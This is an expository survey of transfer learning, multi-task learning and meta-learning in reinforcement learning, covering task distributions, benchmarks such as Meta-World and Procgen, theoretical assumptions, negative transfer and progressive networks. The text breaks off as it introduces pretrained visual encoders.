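# Transfer learning, multi-task learning and meta-learning as routes to generalisation in reinforcement learning

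## Tasks, task distributions and kinds of generalisation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. Most of its well-known agents are specialists. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) cites agents that control fusion plasma, steer stratospheric balloons or manage a power grid, each of which learned a single task. An agent for a second task usually has to learn from scratch, which takes a lot of training. A standard algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of steps even for the toy problem of finding an unknown point on a circle, according to *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023).

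Three families of methods are meant to carry learning over from one task to another. Transfer learning applies what an agent learned on one task to a later one. Multi-task learning trains one agent on many tasks at once. Meta-learning also trains across many tasks, but the aim is for the agent to learn new tasks quickly. Researchers in these three areas often mean different things by "generalisation".

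### A single task

At each step, an agent receives the state, which is a description of the situation (for a robot arm, this might be the positions of the gripper and the objects on the table). It picks an action, then receives a numerical reward and the next state. The policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and its return is the weighted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

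Formally, a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. This strict definition produces a great many tasks. For example, pushing a puck to a spot two centimetres further left is a different task because the reward function has changed.

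Most agents learn a value function alongside the policy. A common kind, Q(s, a), estimates the return that follows from taking action a in state s. It is recursive, since Q(s, a) equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected Q of the next state and action. In actor-critic algorithms, one network, the critic, learns Q, and its estimates guide updates to a second network, the actor, which is the policy. Wulfmeier, Byravan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Foundations for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that the critic entangles knowledge of how the world moves, how the agent behaves and what earns reward. If only the reward changes, the critic's estimates are wrong, even though what the agent learned about how objects move still holds.

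### Many tasks

Generalisation across tasks needs a collection of tasks and probabilities for drawing them, which together form the task distribution, written p. The tasks usually share states and actions but differ in rewards, dynamics or starting states.

A contextual MDP is a compact way to write such a collection. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) defines it as a function from a parameter, the context, to an MDP. The paper's motivating example is a website whose visitors behave differently depending on their age, gender and device, which the site might not know. For a robot, the context could be gravity, a payload or the length of a limb. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the context constant within an episode and specifies one set of contexts for training and another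 for testing. The generalisation gap is the drop in average return from the training contexts to the test contexts. It is a useful measure but a poor sole objective, because an agent that acts at random has a gap of about zero.

How well an agent can generalise depends heavily on whether it can observe the context. *Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a small example in which the context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An agent that has no memory and cannot observe the context cannot work out the right action, however long it trains.

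### Three objectives

J(π, M) denotes the expected return of policy π on task M, and square brackets contain any information available to the policy besides the current state. The three families maximise the following objectives.

| Family | Quantity to maximise | What the brackets hold |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | J(π[S], T) | what the agent kept from source task S, for use on target task T |
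| Multi-task learning | the average, over tasks M drawn from p, of J(π[z], M) | z, a label that identifies task M |
| Meta-learning | the average, over tasks M drawn from p, of J(π[D], M) summed over episodes K+1 to H | D, the agent's experience of M so far |

Transfer is sequential, and Wulfmeier and colleagues assume that the agent can gather nothing more from the source task once it has moved to the target. The agent may carry over a policy, a value function, a model of the dynamics, a model of the reward, or recorded data. They list three ways to measure the benefit, which are the agent's initial return on the target task, the amount of target data it needs to reach a given return, and its final return. These measures can disagree, since a pretrained agent may start far ahead of one trained from scratch but finish no better.

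Multi-task learning keeps every task available throughout training, so it has no such sequence. It normally has no separate test set either, so its score is the average performance on the training tasks.

Meta-learning has two nested processes. The inner loop adapts to one task over a trial of H episodes. The much slower outer loop runs across many sampled tasks and shapes the inner loop to improve its adaptation. The objective excludes rewards from the first K episodes of each trial. With K = 0, every reward counts, so the objective measures return during adaptation. With a larger K, it measures return afterwards, so the agent can take risks while exploring in the first K episodes without lowering its score. Beck and colleagues stress that meta-training takes far more data than ordinary training, so it makes sense mainly where agents often need to adapt.

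Biedenkapp's example shows how the three differ. Suppose both contexts are equally likely and an episode is a single action. A multi-task agent reads the context off its label and earns 1 every time. A good meta-learner has no label, so it guesses in the first episode and uses the reward to choose correctly in every later one. Its expected total is H − ½ if K = 0, and its score is perfect if K = 1. A transfer agent that trained only on context 0 has learned to choose action 1. When moved to context 1, it earns nothing, which is worse than choosing at random, until further training changes its choice. This is negative transfer, in which earlier training on one task harms performance on another.

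The boundaries between the families are loose. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat meta-learning as a special case of transfer that directly optimises the ability to transfer. Beck and colleagues treat multi-task learning as generally the easier version of meta-learning, because the agent is given a label for its task and need not work out which one it faces. This label is commonly a "one-hot" vector, all zeros except for a single 1 that marks the task. A task outside the training set would put the 1 in a position whose meaning the network could not have learned from the training tasks.

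### Zero-shot use, in-context adaptation and fine-tuning

An agent can meet an unfamiliar task in three ways. Beck and colleagues' running example of a robot chef can illustrate all three. The robot has learned to cook in training kitchens and is now in a customer's home.

In zero-shot use, the robot has no experience of the new kitchen and learns nothing further, so its performance depends entirely on how well its existing policy fits. With in-context adaptation, the network's weights also stay fixed, but the robot has a memory. It opens the wrong drawer, finds the spoons in the next one, and goes straight to them the following time. In fine-tuning, the training algorithm keeps running in the new kitchen and changes the weights.

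Fine-tuning needs no special preparation, because training simply resumes from the saved network. Meta-learning must happen before adaptation, and it can prepare an agent for either kind of adaptation, by training a memory or by finding initial weights from which a few updates greatly improve performance.

Researchers use "zero-shot" inconsistently. Kirk and colleagues rule out further training and any data from the test tasks before the test episode, but they allow a policy with memory to adjust within that episode. Under the stricter definition, this adjustment is in-context adaptation. A "zero-shot" result from an agent with memory may therefore depend substantially on learning during the test episode.

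### Variations and new tasks

Apart from how an agent adapts, it also matters how far the test task is from the training tasks. A robot arm that has pushed a puck to fifty positions and must now push it to a fifty-first faces the same kind of task with different parameters. If it has only ever pushed and grasped, and must now open a drawer, it faces a new kind of task. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) calls the first difference parametric and the second non-parametric. Changing the puck's coordinates can produce every version of "reach the puck", but it cannot produce "open the window".

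Much early work on meta-learning tested agents only on variations of a single task. In a common test, a simulated robot ran in different directions, and each direction counted as a task. Running in a new direction does require the agent to adapt, but success is poor evidence that it could learn to open a door. Yu and colleagues built their benchmark largely for that reason.

Some variations between tasks are harder to generalise to than others. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for instance, only physical properties such as gravity and friction change, and the reward stays the same. A test value may fall inside the range the agent trained on (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation). In an intermediate case, the agent has seen each value before but not in that combination. For example, a robot arm trained with heavy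 pucks on smooth tables and light pucks on rough ones might be tested with a heavy puck on a rough table. Kirk and colleagues also counted which features vary between tasks in 55 environments. Starting states, which include layouts, vary in 42 of them and appearance in 29, but rewards vary in only 20 and dynamics in 19. They attribute this partly to engineering, since rearranging or repainting a simulated scene is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

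Whether something counts as a variation or a new task is partly a matter of convention. In *RLBench*, James, Ma and colleagues (2019) treat "pick up the apple" and "pick up the banana" as two variations of one task, but note that they could be two tasks. Some tasks that look distinct also overlap. For certain starting positions, closing a drawer and pushing a block are nearly the same problem. The number of tasks therefore means little without the rule used to count them. For example, Yu and colleagues describe one of their task sets both as 10 environments and as 500 training tasks, because each environment has 50 arrangements of object and goal.

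### The test beds

Four benchmarks supply much of the evidence on these methods, and they test quite different things.

The oldest is Atari. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gave agents a common interface to games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. Each game is a separate task, in which the agent typically receives the screen image, chooses among 18 joystick actions, and earns reward when the score rises. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games and tested them on fifty others, but the agents learned each test game from scratch, so only the training method carried over. The games differ so much in looks, controls and aims that sharing learning between them is hard, and Yu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found substantial negative transfer.

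Procgen, at the other extreme, tests agents on variations of a task and never on new tasks. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, wrote 16 games whose levels an algorithm generates from a random seed. Each game is a contextual MDP with the seed as its context. An agent trains on 500 levels of one game (200 in the easy mode) and then plays unseen levels of that game zero-shot. Agents overfitted badly to small training sets, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as Atari does. These agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests with levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

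RLBench, by James and colleagues, has 100 hand-designed tasks for a simulated Franka Panda arm with cameras, from reaching a target to putting a tray in an oven. Reward is sparse, with only +1 on completion, but motion planners supply unlimited demonstrations. The few-shot challenge gives a system a handful of demonstrations of each unseen task, then tests it on new arrangements of that task. Much of the work on RLBench is therefore on imitation rather than learning from reward. *HDFlow* (2026) still uses RLBench, training on 18 of the tasks with 100 successful and 50 failed demonstrations of each.

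Meta-World is the benchmark built for comparing multi-task learning and meta-learning, and it needs the most careful reading. It has 50 manipulation tasks for one simulated Sawyer arm, all with the same 39-number observation and 4-number action. Success usually means bringing an object within a small distance, such as 5 cm, of its goal. (Its reward functions have changed between versions, which complicates comparisons across papers.) The main task sets are these:

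| Set | Training | Test | Goal position | Task label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT10 | 10 tasks | the same 10 | visible | yes |
| MT50 | 50 tasks | the same 50 | visible | yes |
| ML1 | 1 task, 50 arrangements | the same task, 50 other arrangements | hidden | no |
| ML10 | 10 tasks | 5 held-out tasks | hidden | no |
| ML45 | 45 tasks | 5 held-out tasks | hidden | no |

The MT10 tasks include reaching, pushing, inserting a peg and opening a door, a drawer and a window. Yu and colleagues describe object and goal positions in the MT sets as fixed. These positions vary in the version that McLean and colleagues document, and each task has 50 goal locations at evaluation.

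MT and ML scores are both average success rates, but comparing them does not show which method is better, because the agents are tested under different conditions. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, a multi-task version of soft actor-critic, a standard actor-critic algorithm, reached 68.3% on MT10, while RL², a meta-learner with memory, reached 35.8% on the ML10 test tasks. The multi-task agent was tested on tasks it had practised, and its input included the goal's coordinates and a task label. RL² was tested on five tasks absent from its training, with zeros in place of the coordinates, and had to work out from a few episodes what each task required. On its own ten training tasks, RL² reached 86.9%.

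The fall from 86.9% to 35.8% is the more informative comparison because the agent is the same and only the tasks differ. McLean and colleagues similarly report that current meta-learning methods perform worse on the new tasks in ML10 and ML45 than on the variations in ML1.

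## What each route assumes that tasks share

Meta-learning assumes that test tasks resemble the training tasks. In Meta-World's ML10 set, the held-out tasks resemble the training tasks only loosely, which could account for much of RL²'s drop in performance on them. Transfer and multi-task learning make different assumptions, so the same change of task can make one kind of agent fail without affecting another.

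### The three assumptions

Transfer learning assumes that something the agent learned in the source task still holds in the target task. Wulfmeier and colleagues list what can change between the two: the reward, the dynamics, the way states appear to the agent, the starting states, and the available states or actions, as when a policy moves to a robot with a different body. Each change invalidates a different part of what the agent retained. New lighting, for example, can make a policy's input unrecognisable even though the best actions are the same.

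*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the relation between source and target tasks using an abstraction, which maps each detailed state to a summary such as "in front of a closed door". The transfer cover is the set of target states whose summaries also occur in the source task. The agent can reuse what it learned in the source task only in these states.

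Multi-task learning needs structure that one network can represent for all the tasks at once, and usually a task label. *Learning to Adapt* (2026) treats the label as a part of the state that stays fixed during an episode, which turns the collection of tasks into a single large MDP. This makes the problem well defined, but training becomes more efficient only if the tasks have something in common. Theorists often assume that each task's value function is a weighted sum of the same few features, with task-specific weights. Under this assumption, *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) shows that reusing features from earlier tasks can reduce the amount of recorded data a later task needs.

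Meta-learning assumes that test tasks could have come from the training distribution p. Since the agent isn't told which task it faces, its experience must also reveal this early enough to be useful. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) proves that if hidden tasks require different actions at the same observation, the memory of any near-optimal agent must also distinguish those tasks.

### Ten doors

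Suppose a corridor has ten doors, one of which hides a reward of 1. An agent opens one door per episode for ten episodes, and the reward stays behind the same door. Each reward position is a separate task, and all ten are equally likely.

An agent with a label that identifies the right door earns 10. An agent that tries a new door each episode until it finds the right one, then keeps opening it, is equally likely to find it in any of the ten episodes, so it earns between 1 and 10, with an average of 5.5. An agent with neither a label nor a memory has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right door in each episode whatever its policy, so its expected total is 1. An agent with a policy copied from a different door keeps opening that door and earns 0 until it explores. If it tries a random door in one episode out of ten, it will find the right one about once in a hundred episodes.

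Now suppose that the agents train only on doors 1 to 5 and the reward is then behind door 7.

| Agent | All ten doors in training and test | Doors 1–5 in training and test | Doors 1–5 in training, door 7 in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a label | 10 | 10 | arbitrary |
| Searches and remembers | 5.5 | 8 | 3 on average if it keeps searching |
| Has neither | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Copies a policy from another door | 0 until it explores | 0 until it explores | 0 until it explores |

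The labelled agent fails because the seventh position of its one-hot label was always zero during training, so the weights attached to that position still have their random starting values. A more informative label, such as the door's distance along the corridor, might let the network extrapolate.

For the searching agent, the failed assumption is that the test task comes from the training distribution. In training, the reward was always behind one of doors 1 to 5, and learning this raised the agent's expected return there from 5.5 to 8. When the reward is behind door 7, the agent wastes its first five episodes on those doors, and training never showed it what to do after five failures. If it then opens the remaining doors in random order, it averages 3, which is less than the 5.5 of an agent that searches all ten doors without any such training. Beck and colleagues note that a meta-learner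 whose inner loop is an ordinary gradient update can, under specific conditions, still learn a task from outside the distribution.

The other two agents could already fail before door 7 came up. An agent without a task label or memory works well only if one fixed behaviour suits every task, and a copied policy works well only if the source and target tasks have the same best action.

### When shared features are enough

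In the door example, the tasks have little in common that could help with a new one. Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, study a more favourable case, in which an agent learns features on several source tasks and reuses them, frozen, on a target. They assume that the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a has the form φ(s, a) · μ(s′), where φ and μ are vectors of d numbers. Roughly, φ summarises what matters about the current state and action, and μ describes how likely each next state is given that summary. They also assume that the true φ is among the candidates that the learner considers. Four more conditions do most of the work:

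- All tasks share φ. Otherwise the learned features may leave out what matters in the target.
- The target's μ is a weighted sum of the source tasks' μ, with weights that may depend on the next state. Any transition that is possible in the target must therefore be possible in at least one source. Without this, the most rewarding target state could be one that no source task ever showed the agent how to reach.
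- In each source task, some policy explores all d directions of the feature space. Otherwise the best target policy may depend on features that the agent never observed.
- The agent has "generative access" to the source tasks, meaning that it can set a simulator to any state and action and sample what happens next.

Regret is the total return that an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start (10 − 5.5 = 4.5 for the agent searching ten doors). Agarwal and colleagues prove that regret over T target episodes of H steps grows no faster than ᾱH²d^1.5√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of states does not appear in this bound, which matches that of an agent that knew the true features all along, apart from the factor ᾱ. This factor measures the size of the weights in the second condition. It equals 1 if the target is a fixed mixture of the sources, and it can become very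 large if the target often visits states that were rare in the sources.

The need for generative access is the least obvious condition. Suppose one source task takes place in red rooms and another in blue rooms, with the same floor plan. An agent that learns in each separately may encode "by the window" as 1 in red rooms and 2 in blue rooms, and "by the door" the other way round. Both codes work during training, but in a target task with rooms of both colours, the same code stands for two different places. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for any pre-training algorithm limited to ordinary interaction, there is a set of tasks where this happens. With probability at least ½, a policy that sees only the learned features then falls short of the best return by at least ½ (the best return in their experiments is 1). A simulator solves the problem because the agent can start from a red room and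 sample the next state from the blue task, which links the two codes. The alternative is to assume that every observation is reachable in every source task, but they consider this too strong to hold in practice.

Experiments on a simulated combination lock with five source tasks support this. When all the tasks shared their observations, agents with transferred features solved the target in about 8,000 episodes, with or without generative access. A strong algorithm learning from scratch needed about 181,000, though this varied enormously between its five runs. When each source task had its own observations, the agent with generative access needed 7,764 episodes and the agent without it never solved the target. Features from a single source task failed in both settings, because two states that behave identically in one task can get the same code. These counts exclude episodes on the source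 tasks, so they show that transfer reduced the number of episodes needed on the target, but not necessarily the total.

Multi-task learning requires tasks to share less. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Huang and colleagues in which the tasks share φ but their μ can differ arbitrarily. The condition on μ covers target tasks that the agent has never seen, which do not arise in multi-task learning.

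### When tasks come from one distribution

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) assumes that training and test tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution and have the same states, actions and episode length. It also assumes that the agent does not know which task it has drawn, but it drops the assumption of shared features.

Their first result covers agents that cannot learn during the test. If different tasks have opposite best actions, no policy can be close to the best on every task, and training can at most achieve the best average across tasks. An agent can do better if the tasks share more structure. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) trains on a single context, such as one value of friction, and assumes that the dynamics and rewards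 change smoothly with the context. The agent must observe the context and know the rates of change. It can then adjust each recorded transition to approximate what would have happened in a nearby context. For a given policy, the error in its value estimates grows with the square of the distance from the training context. The ten doors don't meet the smoothness assumption, because the reward for opening a door jumps from 1 to 0 when the prize moves to the next one.

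Ye and colleagues then let the agent interact with the test task for K episodes. As K grows without limit, pre-training matters little. They construct a set of tasks for which knowing the exact probability of every task reduces regret by at most a factor of 16 in the long run. Pre-training provides a fixed amount of information, and the agent eventually learns far more from the test task.

Pre-training can help a great deal when the number of episodes is limited. Ye and colleagues' algorithm first collects a small set of policies that includes a good one for nearly every task in the distribution. At test time it runs the policy with the highest predicted return and discards it if the actual return falls short. Over K episodes, its regret grows roughly as √(CK), where C is the smallest number of tasks that together account for nearly all of the probability. Without pre-training, the usual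 bound is √(SAHK) for S states, A actions and H steps, so the gain is large if a few tasks dominate. If many tasks are equally likely and each has its own best action, the gain can disappear. Ye and colleagues show this with a version of the door problem in which the agent still has to test the options one by one. The guarantee also requires the test task to come from the training distribution, and they leave other cases open.

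Brunskill and Li (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an agent that learns to recognise tasks it has met before. They call the setting multi-task, but the tasks arrive in sequence and without labels, which is closer to meta-learning as defined here. In the first phase, the agent learns each task from scratch and groups tasks that appear to be the same. In the second, it compares each new task with these groups, rules out the ones that do not fit, and reuses the data from the one that remains. The number of mistakes per task in the second phase then depends mainly on the number of distinct tasks and no longer on the number of states and actions.

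Brunskill and Li need five conditions for this:

- The agent knows an upper limit on the number of distinct tasks.
- No task is too rare, or the first phase may miss it. For ten equally likely tasks, their formula gives a first phase of 53 tasks for a 95% chance of meeting them all.
- Any two tasks differ by more than a known amount Γ in at least one state and action. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Γ² visits, so near-identical tasks are expensive to distinguish.
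- The agent can get from any state to any other in a reasonable number of steps on average. Otherwise it may never reach the state that gives the task away.
- Each task lasts long enough for the agent to identify it.

Even an agent that knows all the possible tasks perfectly still incurs regret while identifying which one it faces. Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if each pair of tasks is guaranteed only to differ at some state and action, regret must grow at least in proportion to the number of tasks. This is because each test may rule out only one task, as each wrong door does in the ten-door example. Regret can grow more slowly under stronger assumptions about how easily the agent can identify the task from experience.

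### Why unfamiliar tasks call for memory

So far, memory has mattered because the agent could not see which task it faced. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that memory also matters when everything is visible. For example, the labelled agent at door 7 has a label that specifies the task completely, but it never learned to read that label, so its best option is to search. Nothing in training would have taught it to search, because the label was always enough.

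Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can follow a map or peek through the windows of every enclosure. Peeking works 95% of the time in any zoo. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so standard training favours the map. In a new zoo, peeking is better if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps.

After training, many different MDPs are consistent with the agent's data, and each has some probability of being the true one. The "epistemic POMDP" represents this epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge) as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. Each episode starts with a random draw from the candidate MDPs, and the agent sees the ordinary state but not which candidate it is in. If the initial probabilities are right, a policy's expected return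 in this POMDP equals its expected return at test time, so the best policy for the POMDP is also the best at test time. Such a policy generally needs memory, because early events in an episode are evidence about which candidate is true.

The difference matters in a game where an agent sees a picture of clothing and guesses its label until it is right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. Suppose it considers "shirt" 64% likely and "coat" 36% likely. If it remembers its guesses, it can try "shirt" and then "coat", for an expected loss of 0.36. If it doesn't, its best policy is to guess at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36, for an expected loss of 0.96. A memoryless policy that always chooses the most likely label will repeat "shirt" forever 36% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues found that an agent trained with DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm,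 repeated wrong guesses in this way. Versions that guessed at random after a mistake, or eliminated wrong labels, did equally well in training and better on new pictures.

The epistemic POMDP resembles the meta-learning problem, and its mathematics is close to that of the Bayes-adaptive MDPs used in meta-learning, but its uncertainty has a different source. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) points out that meta-learning assumes the task actually varies, while the epistemic POMDP has one true MDP that the agent has not fully learned. Training on enough environments could therefore remove the uncertainty.

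Ghosh and colleagues also tested a practical approximation on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. They trained four policies on overlapping samples of the levels, penalised disagreement between them, and combined them into one policy that can still choose an action if any of the four favours it. It beat PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, on unseen levels of three games and matched it on the fourth. With only 50 levels of the Maze game, PPO's test return fell below that of its untrained policy, while the combined policy's did not. The combined policy has no memory, so these results support the argument about uncertainty more than the argument for memory. The evidence for memory comes from the guessing game and the theory.

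### How earlier training does harm

Negative transfer occurs when the target differs from the source in a way that changes the best action, and the agent relies too heavily on its earlier learning to detect the change in time. *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* (2025) isolates the effect in a problem where the best action is the opposite of a binary variable that equals 1 in 90% of source cases but 50% of target cases. An agent that treated its source estimates as correct for the target kept losing reward at a steady rate, while one that learned only from the target made up for its late start because its losses shrank over time.

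Adding sources can reduce performance if the agent pools them indiscriminately. In *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026), a policy that used data from every source was materially worse than one that used only target data in 84 of 150 runs. Selecting the sources reduced this number to 21. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) gave an agent two sources close to the target and one far from it, and found that relying on the most informative source avoided negative transfer.

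Too narrow a set of source tasks can also harm transfer. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) trained add-on networks to correct the actions of an existing robot policy, using only two source tasks. One training recipe raised success on those two tasks from 18% to 87%, but reduced it on 18 other tasks from 23% to 5.4%. On those 18 tasks, the corrections turned a failure into a success in 4.1% of all attempts and a success into a failure in 21.6%. Two other recipes also did harm. As the number of source tasks rose to 16 and then 112, all three recipes fixed more failures and caused fewer. The first recipe's two-task result comes from a single training run, but the effect is large.

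Brunskill and Li's agent has a guarantee against negative transfer because it reuses old data only after the new task has matched one of its groups. Otherwise, it explores like a single-task learner, and in the worst case it needs about as much experience as one. This protection depends on checking old knowledge against the new task, which requires exploration and is impossible in zero-shot use without memory.

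### The assumptions side by side

| Route | What may vary between tasks | What the agent knows about the task | What adaptation costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer learning | anything that leaves the reused part valid, such as the reward if the agent keeps a dynamics model | its own experience of the target, if it has any | nothing in zero-shot use; otherwise target episodes, including those needed to undo misleading habits |
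| Multi-task learning | anything that one network can represent, within the training tasks | a label, usually | nothing on the training tasks; further training if a new label has no learned meaning |
| Meta-learning | whatever varies across the training distribution, if experience reveals it | its states, actions and rewards so far | exploration on each new task, after expensive meta-training |

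## Transfer by reusing trained networks

The simplest way to transfer learning is to continue training an already trained network on the target task. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that this can help in two ways. The network starts closer to a good policy, and because a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own training data, a better policy also gives it more useful data. A poor starting network can hurt learning in both ways.

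### Copying, freezing and resetting

Suppose an agent has learned to play an Atari game from the screen image. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, used a typical network for this. Three convolutional layers detect visual patterns wherever they appear on the screen, a layer of 256 units combines the patterns, and an output layer gives the policy and a value estimate. Reusing such a network takes four steps:

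1. Train it on the source game, usually until the score stops improving.
2. Choose which layers to copy. The others start again from random weights. The output layer often needs fresh weights because the target has different actions.
3. Choose which copied layers to freeze, so that further training cannot change them.
4. Continue training on the target.

Freezing layers saves computation and preserves what they learned, but frozen layers cannot adjust if observations in the target task look different. Whether to reuse the critic is a separate decision, because its old value estimates would misdirect policy updates after a change of reward. A source policy trained by imitation may have no critic to copy. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) had this problem with an agent for the dungeon game NetHack in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*,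 so they froze the rest of the network and trained only the value output for 500 million steps before fine-tuning the policy.

### Measuring the benefit

In a 2009 survey, Matthew Taylor and Peter Stone set out five measures of transfer. Three are the ones Wulfmeier and colleagues list: jumpstart (the gain before any training on the target), time to threshold and final performance. The fourth is the total reward the agent earns during training, or the area under its learning curve. The fifth, the transfer ratio, divides the total reward with transfer by the total reward without it.

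Here is an invented example, with success rates on a target task in per cent:

| Training steps on the target | 0 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 90 |
| Pretrained | 30 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 70 |

The pretrained agent has a jumpstart of 30 points, but its final performance is 20 points worse. The time-to-threshold comparison depends on the threshold chosen, since the pretrained agent reaches 50% first but only the agent trained from scratch reaches 75%. Over the five tests, the pretrained agent scores a total of 275 and the other agent 220, a transfer ratio of 1.25. If both agents stay at their final levels for three more tests, the totals become 485 and 490, and the ratio drops just below 1. The same pair of agents can therefore show positive or negative transfer depending on when the experiment stops. None of the five measures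 accounts for the training done on the source.

### Progressive networks

Fine-tuning overwrites the source network. Rusu and colleagues designed progressive networks to avoid this. The network for the first task, called a column, stays frozen once trained. The second task gets a new column with random weights, and each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it in both columns. If h stands for the activity of a layer in the old column and h′ for one in the new column, then

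h′ᵢ = f(W h′ᵢ₋₁ + U hᵢ₋₁),

where f sets negative values to zero and training adjusts only W and U. If the old features are useless, training can shrink U towards zero. A third task adds a third column with connections from the first two, and so on. (In practice, the signals from old columns also pass through a small extra layer that compresses them.)

Rusu and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on altered versions of Pong (for example, with flipped, zoomed or noisy images), on different Atari games, and on 3D mazes. The table gives their mean transfer ratio in per cent, with the median in brackets.

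| Method | Pong versions | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Copy the network, train only the output layer | 35 (7) | 41 (21) | 88 (85) |
| Copy the network, train all of it | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
| Two columns, the first one random and frozen | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| Progressive, two columns | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |
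| Progressive, four columns | not reported | 141 (116) | not reported |

Training only the output layer, a common method in image recognition, failed here even between versions of Pong. The network with a random first column is a control. It scored 134% on Pong although its first column had learned nothing, so part of the progressive network's 209% must come from something other than transfer, perhaps the extra size. On Atari the control scored 96%, so the gains there seem to come from earlier learning.

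The Atari experiment used Pong, River Raid and Seaquest as sources and twelve other games as targets. Progressive networks produced positive transfer on eight targets and negative transfer on two, while full fine-tuning produced positive transfer on five. The median advantage is small, though (116% with four columns against 110% for fine-tuning), and with two columns the means are almost identical. Each score also averages the best 3 of 25 runs with different settings, so it reflects performance after a lot of tuning and is a poor guide to a typical run.

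Because the old columns stay intact, Rusu and colleagues could measure how strongly the new policy depended on each old layer. When Pong was mirrored left to right, the new column reused both visual layers but had to relearn the layer above them, since the paddle and ball were in different places. The new column had to learn some new low-level vision when going from ordinary to noisy Pong, but it reused all of the old vision when going from noisy to ordinary Pong. Transfer between two tasks can therefore work much better in one direction than the other.

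On Atari, the worst negative transfer came when the new column relied entirely on old visual features and learned none of its own, while the best results came from combining old and new features. Rusu and colleagues suggest that negative transfer may happen because the old features lead quickly to a mediocre solution that training cannot escape, or because they support a policy just good enough that the agent stops exploring.

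The design has two drawbacks. The number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks, although much of the added capacity goes unused. The agent also needs a task label to select a column.

### Variants of one Atari game

Rusu and colleagues picked their target games at random, and some pairs had nothing obvious in common. Many Atari games have modes and difficulty settings that change the rules, the enemies or the player's abilities, so one game can supply a set of related tasks. In 2018, researchers proposed using these variants to test generalisation, and tried them with DQN. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely, helped DQN learn features that were easier to reuse and fine-tune.

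Five years later, *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* extended the test to pretraining on several variants at once. It trained agents with the actor-critic algorithm IMPALA, then fine-tuned them on unseen variants of the same game. For the same total amount of pretraining data, agents trained on more variants generalised better. This advantage could persist after 200 million frames of fine-tuning, a common budget for learning an Atari game from scratch, so it was more than a jumpstart. As the number of variants grew, larger networks also became critical to good performance, although small ones had long been standard for Atari.

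The results so far concern variations, in the sense used for Meta-World. For new tasks, the evidence is more about learning speed. *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer* (2022) pretrained a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions, on recorded play from several games, then fine-tuned it on different ones. Mean performance was 23% higher than when the same algorithm, EfficientZero, was trained from scratch, and up to 71% higher in some cases. But the benchmark allows only 100,000 steps per game, so these gains are in early learning and don't establish whether final performance also improves.

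### Pretrained visual encoders

The encoder is the part of a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers for the policy to use. It looks like the safest part to transfer, since recognising objects is useful in almost any task, and it can learn from images without rewards. Researchers usually pretrain it on a large collection of images or recordings, freeze it, and train only the policy.

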